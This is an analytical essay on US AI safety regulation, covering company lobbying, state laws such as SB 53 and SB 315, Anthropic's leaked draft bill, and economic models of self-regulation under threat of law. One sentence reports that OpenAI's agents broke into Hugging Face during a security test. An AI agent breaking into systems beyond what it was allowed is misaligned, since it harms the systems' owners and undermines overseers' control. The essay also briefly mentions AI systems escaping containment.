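By spring 2026, OpenAI's Lehane was calling the company's approach to the states "reverse federalism", in which large states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard, whether or not Congress acts. He told Politico that California, New York and Illinois were always going to regulate, so the only question was "what kind" of rules they would adopt. He said tech lobbyists had used the same method on data privacy, winning near-identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass one. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they did not let people sue over violations.

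OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) set out the company's federal plan on 2 June. Congress would base a federal law on the requirements of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and override state laws on the same risks. The law would also require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block it, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI also wrote that developers should get no blanket protection from liability for severe harms.

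Under the March 2025 request, companies would have cooperated voluntarily in return for preemption, whereas the 2026 plan would impose audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections on every large developer. The outcome for the states is much the same, because they would lose the power to regulate frontier safety. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about catastrophic risk, still thought the exchange might be acceptable if the details were good, and called it a possible "Minimum Viable Deal" in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

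OpenAI argues for matching laws on grounds of safety as well as cost. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argues that a patchwork of laws would be hard for regulators to enforce and would divert developers' resources from safety work. He wants states to keep to frameworks, incident reports and audits, and to leave technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems. He calls going further "policy creep". He also praises the three existing laws for their alignment, so the divergence he warns about is mostly in the future. His point about federal expertise is a good reason for Congress to fund CAISI, but a weaker reason to stop a state from asking for more than an audit.

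The careful developer in the earlier example would do the same if it expected nothing from Congress. OpenAI has added staff to carry out the strategy. In September, Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that the company had hired experienced lobbyists from Amazon and Meta to work on state policy.

### The Illinois audit

In mid-May 2026, OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 with its audit requirement included. Calvin had expected the company to follow that logic and ask Illinois to copy the California and New York laws, which don't require audits, and he said he was pleasantly surprised. He thought the endorsement looked like a deliberate reset after a period in which OpenAI's lobbying had been "reactive and haphazard". MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* also describes a sudden change of position by a key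 participant in the debate, and notes that advocates had failed to get audits into either of the earlier laws.

Anthropic also endorsed the bill, but much of the industry opposed it. According to the NYU Stern center, the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress argued that the bill's audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, settled methods or agreed safety standards to audit against. The center considered this argument weak, because audits do not begin until 2028 and auditors will only check whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether a model is dangerous or its safeguards are adequate.

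That limit also made the audit easier for companies to support. A developer that promises little in its framework gives an auditor little to test, and the NYU Stern center notes that several companies make commitments too vague to audit. Even so, OpenAI accepted a yearly inspection that it could have joined the trade groups in lobbying against. AI companies had lost a good deal of public trust by 2026, and Lehane said OpenAI accepted the inspection because relatively strong rules could help halt or reverse the public's growing opposition to AI.

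### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators would examine the largest developers and report imminent dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

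The draft would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 while sparing laws on child safety and some other subjects. In this respect it resembled the FRONTIER Act, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found that it went further and would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model.

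Other critics objected to what Anthropic offered in place of state law. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and Bullock, of LawAI, predicted that they would compete to sell the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or define what counted as a safe model, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. Hashim thought the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on AI systems that escape containment, but that Anthropic had put its business interests first. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company long seen as the safety-minded developer now on the defensive.

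Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said congressional offices had wanted to see what its published policy ideas would look like as a bill. In his statement, reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he added that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because its newest ideas were not ready to become law. He conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz replied that a company's opening offer shows what it would settle for.

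Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with an open letter asking Congress for five kinds of safety rules. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) notes that he also pointed to rules Anthropic had already adopted voluntarily, and that others had received his proposals coolly. A week later he admitted to mistakes over the draft. He said that he had not read it, that his staff had exceeded their task by writing a complete document, and that its preemption language was too broad (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). He also said that the company's position on regulation had not changed and that he would join its state and federal lobbying himself.

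Anthropic was already willing to see state laws replaced in 2025, when Amodei accepted the idea, but the terms had since changed. In 2025, a federal transparency rule would have been stricter than anything in state law because no state had a frontier safety law. By October 2026, three states had one, the FRONTIER Act was before Congress, and incidents that summer had raised expectations.

### What the companies and their backers spent

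AI developers at first spent little on federal lobbying. In disclosures to Congress, OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024, while Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000 for the same years. Meta reported about $24 million for 2024, but that covered all its federal lobbying, including on privacy and antitrust.

Election spending soon far exceeded these sums. Most of it went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network that favors light regulation and one national rulebook in place of state laws, started in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and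 his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, about a third of the network's money according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog. OpenAI says it does not direct the network or have insight into its operations. The watchdog doubts this, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report that Lehane took part in early conversations about the need for industry-friendly policies.

Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal election records, reports that Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an affiliated nonprofit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

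The networks clashed most directly over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts their combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million both networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not give Leading the Future an ally.

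After that the networks grew cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent the most in South Carolina, where two linked committees put $4.8 million into the race on behalf of the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won the election.

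AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to a tracker by the writer Molly White that Stan cites. Most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races lost. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White counted AI and cryptocurrency committees together and found them on the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democratic victory to anger over AI data centres. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

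Companies also spent on state elections. By May 2026, super PACs backed by Meta and Google had put $10.7 million into ten races for California's legislature, according to Politico.

Spending $100 million to raise the chance of preemption by 5 percentage points makes sense only if preemption is worth at least $2 billion to the donors. Nothing in the three state laws costs the industry nearly that much. The donors were probably paying to avoid stricter laws in future, and investors with shares in many AI companies could count the benefit to all those companies. The donors may also have overestimated what the money would buy, or wanted allies in Congress for other reasons.

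### Why OpenAI and Anthropic came to support state laws

One explanation is that the companies came to believe their models were more dangerous. In its June 2026 plan, OpenAI described early signs of AI speeding up its own development and asked for mandatory government testing, which it had not proposed in 2025. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The company later backed more California bills, including one on biological threats. Forkast concludes that the break-in accelerated OpenAI's move towards supporting regulation.

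But the break-in cannot explain OpenAI's original change of position, because the company had endorsed SB 315 two months earlier. OpenAI's public warnings have also changed with the political climate. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that the government should consider licensing powerful models, and less than two years later his company asked for relief from state bills. Anthropic's conduct can also be explained without a change in beliefs, since it has asked for binding rules throughout. Amodei says he founded the company partly to reduce the risk from "everyone in the industry", and his support for state laws is consistent with that.

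The best-supported explanation for OpenAI's lobbying is that it accepted weak rules to avoid strong ones. Lehane came close to saying so when he said the choice in California, New York and Illinois was between kinds of regulation. OpenAI fought the bill with large penalties, pressed for milder versions of the next two, and now wants Congress to stop states from going further. The main evidence against this explanation is the Illinois audit requirement. OpenAI may have seen it as a minor concession, because the first audits are due in 2028 and Congress could replace the state law before then. But OpenAI's federal plan also includes yearly audits, so the company was not simply counting on Congress to remove them. Anthropic's draft bill raises a similar suspicion. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules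 against everyone.

The companies might also have wanted an advantage over rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic already published safety frameworks, so a law requiring them would burden a less careful competitor more. EconoTimes reports that critics on social media suspect Anthropic of trying to handicap developers of open models, and it cites a warning from the investor David Sacks that safeguards could weigh more heavily on small companies. The three state laws give this suspicion limited support. Their heaviest duties don't apply to small companies, so any advantage would have to come at the expense of other large developers.

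No public letter or statement from OpenAI or Anthropic shows such a motive. Their conduct cannot settle the matter, because a company that sincerely feared its rivals' models would also want rules for them. The two motives would lead to different positions on a rule that cost OpenAI or Anthropic more than their competitors, but neither company has yet had to take a position on one.

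## How the threat of a rule makes companies restrain themselves

A company can avoid a strict rule without lobbying against it if it restrains itself enough that few people think the rule is worth fighting for. JUUL, a maker of nicotine vaping devices, limited shop sales of the sweet and fruity flavours that appeal to teenagers. Malhotra (2019), a political economist at Stanford, thinks it did so to avoid a ban on all flavoured products or all shop sales. How much a company restrains itself depends on the regulatory threat, meaning how likely and how strict it expects a rule to be.

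*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models polluters that sign agreements with a regulator because a law might otherwise follow. It takes the threat of a law as given. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), the threat comes from people who would have to campaign for the law, and campaigning is expensive.

### Firms, the public and the cost of a campaign

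The model is about pollution, though Maxwell and colleagues think it also applies to many other kinds of self-regulation. The firms move first and choose how much pollution, if any, to cut voluntarily. The public then sees what they have done and decides whether to campaign for a law. A campaign has a fixed cost, because people must find out how the pollution affects them, learn which remedies would work and agree on a strategy. If the public campaigns, both sides spend money on lobbying, and the two amounts determine how much more the law makes the firms cut. Finally, the firms compete in the market, where every cut, voluntary or compulsory, raises their costs.

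The firms know how each level of pollution control would affect their profits, so they can predict how hard each side would lobby and what law would result. From that they can work out how much pollution they must cut now to keep the public from campaigning for a law.

Companies can usually prevent a law by cutting pollution somewhat less than it would require. The public would have to pay for a campaign to pass the law, while voluntary cuts take no political effort, so the public can be better off accepting the smaller cuts. The companies then spend less on pollution control than they would under the law, and they avoid lobbying costs too.

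Voluntary pollution cuts also change any later fight over regulation. A public that already has cleaner air gains less from further cuts, so it lobbies less. The firms have already used their cheaper ways of cutting pollution, so they resist further cuts more strongly.

If campaigning costs enough, the public won't do it even when the firms do nothing. Economists call the public "blockaded" in that case, and the firms have no political reason to restrain themselves. As campaigning gets cheaper, the firms have to restrain themselves more to prevent it.

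If campaigning costs the public little enough, companies may stop offering any voluntary cuts. In the model, a law adds to what firms have already done, so the public may accept the voluntary cuts and then campaign for more. Preventing that campaign would take such large cuts that firms prefer to make none and fight the law instead. Maxwell and colleagues show that this can happen but doesn't have to. If lobbying costs the public enough once a campaign has begun, firms will restrain themselves even when starting one is free.

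### An example with numbers

Suppose AI developers test a model for z weeks before releasing it, and the public's benefit from the testing is B(z) = 10z − z²/2, so each extra week is worth a little less than the one before. A successful campaign produces a law that requires six weeks of testing, worth B(6) = 60 − 18 = 42 to the public. The campaign costs 10 and succeeds with probability q. If it fails, the developers still test for the number of weeks they had chosen.

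By campaigning, the public has a chance q of gaining the difference between six weeks and what it already has. It stays out when that expected gain is no more than the cost:

q × (B(6) − B(z)) ≤ 10

If success is certain (q = 1), four weeks of voluntary testing is just enough to head off a six-week rule, because B(4) is 32 and the rule would add only 10. If q is 0.42, about two weeks is enough, because B(2) is 18 and the expected gain from the rule is 0.42 × 24, or roughly 10. Once q falls to about 0.24, the public stays out even if the developers do no testing, because the expected gain is 0.24 × 42, which is also roughly 10.

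| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Least testing that keeps the public out | Average testing if developers do nothing and wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 42 percent | 2 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| 24 percent or less | None | None, because nobody campaigns |

Companies' restraint falls faster as the threat of a rule gets weaker. Lowering the chance of success from 100 to 42 percent shortens testing by two weeks, and lowering it only 18 points further, to 24 percent, removes the other two weeks.

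If a campaign costs c and has a chance q of succeeding, the least testing that keeps the public from campaigning is 10 − √(16 + 2c/q). This amount depends only on the ratio c/q, so doubling the cost of a campaign has the same effect as halving its chance of success. A company that wants to do less testing can therefore make campaigns more expensive or less likely to succeed.

The same formula shows that developers may stop restraining themselves when a campaign costs the public too little. Suppose q is 0.5 and each week of testing costs the developers the same amount. If they do no voluntary testing and wait for the campaign, they face an even chance of a six-week rule, or three weeks of testing on average. If the campaign costs 10, about 2.5 weeks of voluntary testing is enough to deter it, so they do that testing. If the campaign costs only 1, deterring it would take about 5.5 weeks, so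 they do better to skip voluntary testing and risk the rule. They switch when the campaign's cost falls below 8.25, because deterring it then takes more than three weeks of testing.

This version leaves out a lot. The law always requires six weeks, whereas in the original model its strictness depends on what both sides spend. The public here acts as one person, knows its chances and campaigns only once. The developers also act as one, pay nothing to fight a campaign and cannot cut their testing after the public has stood down.

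The fixed chance of success, q, is another simplification. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), a regulator can raise the chance of a law by working harder for it. The regulator works less when firms have already acted voluntarily, because it has less to gain. In the example, two weeks of voluntary testing reduces what the law would add from 42 to 24. If advocates reacted like this regulator, voluntary testing would lower q, and developers could head off the law with even less testing than the table shows.

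### Firms that act separately

So far we have assumed that the developers decide together. But a single firm may prefer to let the others restrain themselves, since it would also escape any rule they prevent.

Suppose ten firms each test for four weeks, just enough to keep the public from campaigning for a law. If one firm stops testing, the public campaigns and wins a law that requires every firm to add three weeks. The firm that stopped then tests for three weeks and the other nine for seven. If its lobbying costs are small, it has gained by provoking the law, so an agreement on four weeks will not hold. An agreement on two weeks could hold, because a firm that broke it would have to test for at least three weeks under the law.

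Maxwell and colleagues prove more generally that firms acting separately can still prevent a rule, because each will restrain itself a little if its own contribution decides whether the public campaigns for one. But they restrain themselves less than firms that coordinate, so they succeed only where campaigning is more expensive. Having more firms makes cooperation harder, but it may also change how strict a law would be, so the model does not predict whether firms in crowded industries restrain themselves less. Maxwell and colleagues cite an earlier study that found voluntary pollution cuts were more common in industries with many competitors.

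Frontier AI has few companies, which should make coordination easier. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry while bearing only part of the loss, so developers are likely to take much less care than would be efficient. Nuclear plant operators police one another through an industry body, but according to the paper, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, is still very far from doing the same. The paper suggests compulsory insurance, with insurers setting the safety conditions, as a way to bring in companies that would otherwise stay out.

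The chemical industry dealt with the problem through its trade association. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, American chemical makers feared a wave of public attacks. Their association created a programme called Responsible Care and made following it a condition of membership. Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists behind the model, describes the case in *Regulation* (2003), the Cato Institute's magazine. The programme was meant to restore trust and forestall government intervention, and a former head of the association called it "the industry's franchise to operate".

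Lyon contrasts this with a company that restrained itself to bring about a rule. DuPont was the world's leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but by the 1970s its patents had expired and the business earned little. In 1988 it offered to stop making them by 1999, and two years later governments agreed to phase them out worldwide. DuPont was well ahead in developing substitutes, so it gained more than anyone else from the ban. DuPont's offer also gave regulators evidence that a ban would be affordable, and this was more credible than lobbying alone because the company was bearing the cost itself.

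A developer that tests voluntarily may therefore be trying to make a law seem unnecessary, or to show that rivals could afford to comply with one. Lyon thinks that when a whole industry restrains itself, it usually does so for the first reason, and that a firm acting alone is more often looking for an advantage over competitors.

### Toxic releases in American states

Maxwell and colleagues tested their model on data about toxic chemical releases. From 1987, a federal law made manufacturers report their releases of hundreds of chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first figures in June 1989. This made it much easier for the public to find out who was polluting. Total releases of the 17 chemicals they studied, which no regulation limited at the time, fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992.

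A national fall could have many causes, so the study compared states. For each state and year, it divided releases by the value of goods shipped by the seven main industries responsible. As a proxy for the threat of regulation, it used membership per thousand residents in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Campaigns should be easier to organise where many people already belong to such groups, so the model predicts lower releases there, other things equal.

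The results fit the prediction, though the effect was small. One more member per thousand residents was associated with a ratio of releases to shipments that was 0.018 lower, about 5 percent of the average of 0.357. The average state had only 2.2 members per thousand, so one more is a large increase. The ratio also fell by 0.033 a year regardless of membership, nearly twice the membership effect. Maxwell and colleagues call that effect "highly significant", but by their own figures it is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level and not at the stricter 1 percent level. In a separate comparison, cuts from 1987 to 1992 were larger in states with more members and in states that had started out dirtier.

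Membership could depend on pollution. People who care about the environment may move to clean states, or join a group because their own state is dirty. To avoid this problem, the study predicted each state's membership from education, voting and other characteristics, and used the prediction instead of the real number. This works only if those characteristics don't affect releases in other ways, and they probably do. For example, a state with many graduates may attract cleaner factories.

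Membership also reflects pressures other than the threat of a law, since conservation groups can embarrass a company or organise a boycott. Egorov and Harstad find in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* that boycotts can make firms restrain themselves even where no regulator is active. Investors may also have mattered. Maxwell and colleagues report that share prices dropped when the first release figures came out, and that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their releases more than others in their industry.

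The EPA's voluntary programme for the same chemicals gives similar evidence. In February 1991, the agency asked companies to halve their releases of the 17 chemicals by 1995, with no penalty for refusing. Releases of these chemicals fell 42 percent from 1991 to 1994, while releases of the other reported chemicals fell 22 percent. Companies may have read the programme as a warning that regulation was coming, but the EPA also offered them publicity and technical help.

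The study's largest gap is that nobody collected these figures before 1987, so it cannot show whether publishing them caused the decline. That would have been the best test of whether companies restrain themselves more when campaigning is easier. Releases per dollar of shipments converged across all states except Montana, where they did not fall. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that Montana's public was still blockaded, noting that a single copper company once dominated the state's politics. That could be true, but the explanation covers only one state and was proposed after the result was known.

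### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

The release study cannot show whether voluntary steps really make people less eager for a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on three groups that often demand environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. (Their title uses "preempt" for what companies do when they head off a rule.)

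The researchers first asked people how much they supported a strict law, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary programme by the companies and asked again. Versions of the programme differed in whether the companies promised containers with 70 or 30 percent recycled content, and in whether all or only half of the companies in the industry took part.

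Fairly modest programmes reduced support for the strict law in all three groups, most of all when every company joined. Malhotra's summary reports simulations based on the answers, in which the side that wanted regulation prevailed in 68 percent of cases without self-regulation. That fell to 4 percent if the whole industry made the demanding promise and to 16 percent if it made the weak one. A weak promise thus had most of the effect of a strong one as long as every company made it, and Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective".

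This makes free-riding more important than it is in the model alone. A company that stays out contributes nothing and also makes the other companies' promises less persuasive. Only a handful of companies matter in frontier AI, so an agreement that covers all of them is conceivable, and it might calm the public while requiring little of any company.

The experiments measured what people said in a survey minutes after reading about a programme. They did not follow activists deciding whether to spend a year on a campaign, or officials facing lobbyists. Respondents also learned exactly how many companies had joined and what they had promised, which the public rarely knows about a real industry. The 68 and 16 percent figures come from simulated politics, so they can be used to compare programmes within the experiments but not to estimate the odds for an actual bill. All the issues were environmental,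 and people may be harder to reassure about a technology they think could kill them.

*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports a survey experiment with 1,564 people in Switzerland around a national referendum on how Swiss companies should behave in other countries. About 60 percent initially supported state intervention. Corporate self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially. This is consistent with Malhotra and colleagues' findings, because a small promise can be credible. It also suggests that a new promise would reduce support for regulation less if the company had broken earlier ones.

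Voluntary action can also have the opposite effect. In two studies of corporate practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry, Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that announcing such a change could increase support for a law requiring it, depending on a person's political leanings. Malhotra and colleagues may have found otherwise because they asked about laws that would go much further than what the companies had adopted. A company's example may make a matching law look reasonable and a stricter one look unnecessary. That would be consistent with SB 53, which passed after the leading developers had published safety frameworks of the kind it requires.

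### A cheap gain or a weaker rule

In his article, Lyon defends a favourable view of voluntary restraint. Politics takes money and energy from everyone involved, and it often produces inflexible rules that achieve their aims at unnecessary expense. Companies that act voluntarily can choose their own methods. If they do too little, citizens can still demand more, using the money and energy they saved by not campaigning earlier.

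In the model, this view holds if the firms' restraint is binding and lobbying by one side has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. Voluntary cuts then reduce the further cuts a law would require, but by less than the voluntary cuts themselves. If the public did campaign, it would therefore get larger total cuts and spend less on lobbying, which would leave it better off than if the firms had done nothing. If it stays out instead, it does so because it prefers that outcome, so it is still better off. The firms gain too, since otherwise they would not have restrained themselves.

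In the testing example, the public's gain from voluntary testing depends on q. At q = 0.42, the public gets 18 from two weeks of voluntary testing, compared with about 7.6 (0.42 × 42 − 10) from a campaign if the developers had done nothing. At q = 1, the public gets 32 whether or not the developers test voluntarily, and the developers keep the whole benefit of avoiding the stricter rule.

That calculation treats the public as one person who both pays for the campaign and enjoys the result. In practice, a few advocacy groups pay and millions of people benefit without contributing. For someone who would never have contributed, a certain six-week law is worth 42 and four weeks of voluntary testing only 32. Voluntary testing therefore saves the advocacy groups the cost of a campaign, while everyone else loses two weeks of testing. This seriously weakens the model when it is applied to catastrophic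 risk, where nearly everyone who would benefit from a law takes no part in the campaign. At q = 0.42 the objection disappears, because a campaign against idle developers would bring such a person only 17.6 on average, less than the 32 from voluntary testing.

"Better off" also means better off than after a political fight, which in the model goes badly for the public. Citizens each leave the lobbying to others, so the law ends up weaker than it should be even without self-regulation. Voluntary restraint may move pollution closer to the best level or further from it. When the public is already almost shut out of the political fight, firms do very little, and a law would have required more.

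Critics of corporate environmentalism suspect that companies want this. Maxwell and colleagues cite a charge that Union Carbide used Responsible Care as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices. Dana and Nadler note that the benefits of self-regulation may be smaller than those of a government rule, and that they depend on companies making a genuine effort. The public must also be able to see that effort. In the model, the public knows how much firms have cut, but few outsiders can judge whether an AI developer tested a model thoroughly.

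*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the published version of Egorov and Harstad's model, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative expense but leads to delays. A delay of a few years may not matter much if the harm is a slow build-up of litter, but it could matter a great deal for a technology that improves every few months.

Fleckinger and Glachant show that whether self-regulation benefits society also depends on what else the government can do. If the government can only pass laws, self-regulation makes society better off. If it can also negotiate an agreement with the firms, self-regulation makes society worse off, because firms use it to weaken the threat of a law before bargaining starts and then get easier terms. In a variant where the regulator can affect how strict the law is but not its chance of passing, self-regulation leaves society neither better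 nor worse off.

American AI policy looks more like the bargaining case. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recounts, and it negotiated again before the Joint Commitment of October 2026. Developers' earlier safety measures may have helped them get mild terms both times. The model doesn't prove that they did, and it assumes the regulator wants what is best for the public.

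Maxwell and colleagues conclude that governments should let competitors coordinate on voluntary limits, because antitrust law could otherwise prevent restraint that benefits everyone. They also advise governments to be careful about paying for citizens' advocacy, since firms may give up on restraint if campaigning becomes too easy. The advice on antitrust follows fairly directly from the free-rider problem. The warning about advocacy applies only when campaigns are already cheap. When they are expensive, helping advocates would produce more restraint in the same model.

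### Promises that a company can revise

The argument so far depends on firms being unable to reverse their restraint once the public stops pushing for a rule. Maxwell and colleagues give examples of how a firm might bind itself. A company could build cleaner technology into its factories, or tie its image so closely to a promise that it can never back out. A logging company could sell an environmental group the right to decide how the company cuts trees. They state in a note that restraint which does not bind has "no commitment value and thus no strategic effect".

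Most of what AI developers promise is easier to undo. A developer that tests one model for two months can test the next for two weeks without rebuilding anything. Developers also write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) mentions that Anthropic revised its framework without consulting governments or outside safety researchers, and that outside observers called the revision a significant weakening.

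A company can keep a promise that has no legal force if breaking it would bring on a law. In *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, Glachant (2004) models a polluter that has promised to cut pollution. The polluter keeps its promise if doing so costs no more than the law that would follow, including the lobbying to soften it, discounted because the law comes later. In symbols, it complies when C(B) ≤ δ[C(L) + x(L)], where B is the promised cut, L is the cut the law would require, C is the cost of each, and x is what the company would spend on lobbying. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1, and is lower for a company that cares less about the future.

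Suppose keeping a promise costs a developer $90 million, while breaking it leads to a law that later costs the developer $100 million plus $20 million in lobbying. A patient developer with a discount factor of 0.9 values that later cost at $108 million, so it keeps its promise. A developer with a factor of 0.7 values it at $84 million and breaks its promise. Glachant assumes that a law is sure to follow. If the patient developer saw only a 50 percent chance of one, its expected cost would fall to $54 million and it would also break its promise.

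Companies in a close race are likely to be impatient. A developer that believes the next year will decide who leads the market has little reason to worry about a law that might take three years to pass. Glachant notes that a company may even sign an agreement it intends to break to postpone legislation.

In his later paper, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, Glachant concludes that such agreements can still improve on legislation when lobbying is very effective in Congress and neither the company nor the regulator discounts the future heavily. A badly weakened law is easy to improve on, but it is also a weak punishment for breaking the agreement, so the agreement depends more on the company's patience. AI companies may well meet the lobbying condition, given how much milder SB 53 and the RAISE Act became before they were signed, but it is harder to believe that they are patient enough.

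Revisable promises therefore depend on a lasting threat. In the earlier example, developers choose four weeks of testing when a campaign is sure to succeed. If its chance of success later dropped to 24 percent, as it might if Congress barred states from acting, developers that had bound themselves would still test for four weeks, but those free to revise their promises could stop testing altogether without provoking a campaign.

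Lyon would reply that citizens can always start campaigning again, but that is true only if they notice the change, are still organised and have a legislature that can act. Reputation gives some protection in the meantime. Anthropic has presented itself as the careful developer for years, and the anger over its draft bill in October 2026 showed that departing from that image harms the company. But a company can estimate this harm and decide to accept it, so its image commits it less firmly than building a new factory would.

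SB 53 partly binds large developers to their own safety frameworks. California can fine a developer that ignores its framework, but the developer may still weaken the framework first.

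## What AI developers' safety frameworks show about the effect of state laws

Developers often revise their safety frameworks, so the versions published since 2023 show what companies promised before and after states began to regulate. If state pressure changed the companies' behaviour, there should be some sign of it in the frameworks' publication dates and changes in wording.

### Which frameworks came before the state laws

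In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. All twelve developers had published one before any state law required it.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 two months later. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, days before an international summit in Seoul where leading developers pledged to publish such frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The South Korean company Naver and the start-up Magic published theirs in June and July 2024. The other seven developers all published between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the Paris deadline.

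The Seoul pledge explains this timing better than state pressure does. By February 2025 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 did not become a disclosure bill until July. G42 is based in Abu Dhabi and Cohere in Toronto, yet both published frameworks in the same two weeks as Meta. SB 1047 may still have given Californian companies a reason to keep the pledge, because Wiener was likely to try again. Companies may also have published frameworks to avoid federal or EU regulation, which would also fit the dates.

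| Period | What developers published | Events at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 2023 | First frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI | SB 1047 not yet introduced |
| May to July 2024 | First frameworks from Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic | Seoul summit; SB 1047 before the legislature |
| February 2025 | First frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI | Paris deadline for the Seoul pledge |
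| April to September 2025 | Revisions by OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind | EU code of practice published; California passes SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's compliance document; xAI's renamed framework | SB 53 about to take effect |
| February to July 2026 | Revisions by Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and Naver; a second document from OpenAI | SB 53 in force |

California's influence is easier to see in the last weeks of 2025. On 4 December Anthropic finalised a policy on reporting breaches of its framework, and on 19 December it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. On 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI replaced its "Risk Management Framework" with a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework". The new name is close to the statute's term, "frontier AI framework".

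Microsoft responded to regulation by lowering one of its commitments to the legal minimum. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining that it was aligning the schedule with "regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU code both require a yearly review.

### What the frameworks promised before SB 53

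*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A developer that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks for each criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

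The low scores partly reflect the choice of benchmark, because nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. The scores also measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the developer keeps it or whether it works.

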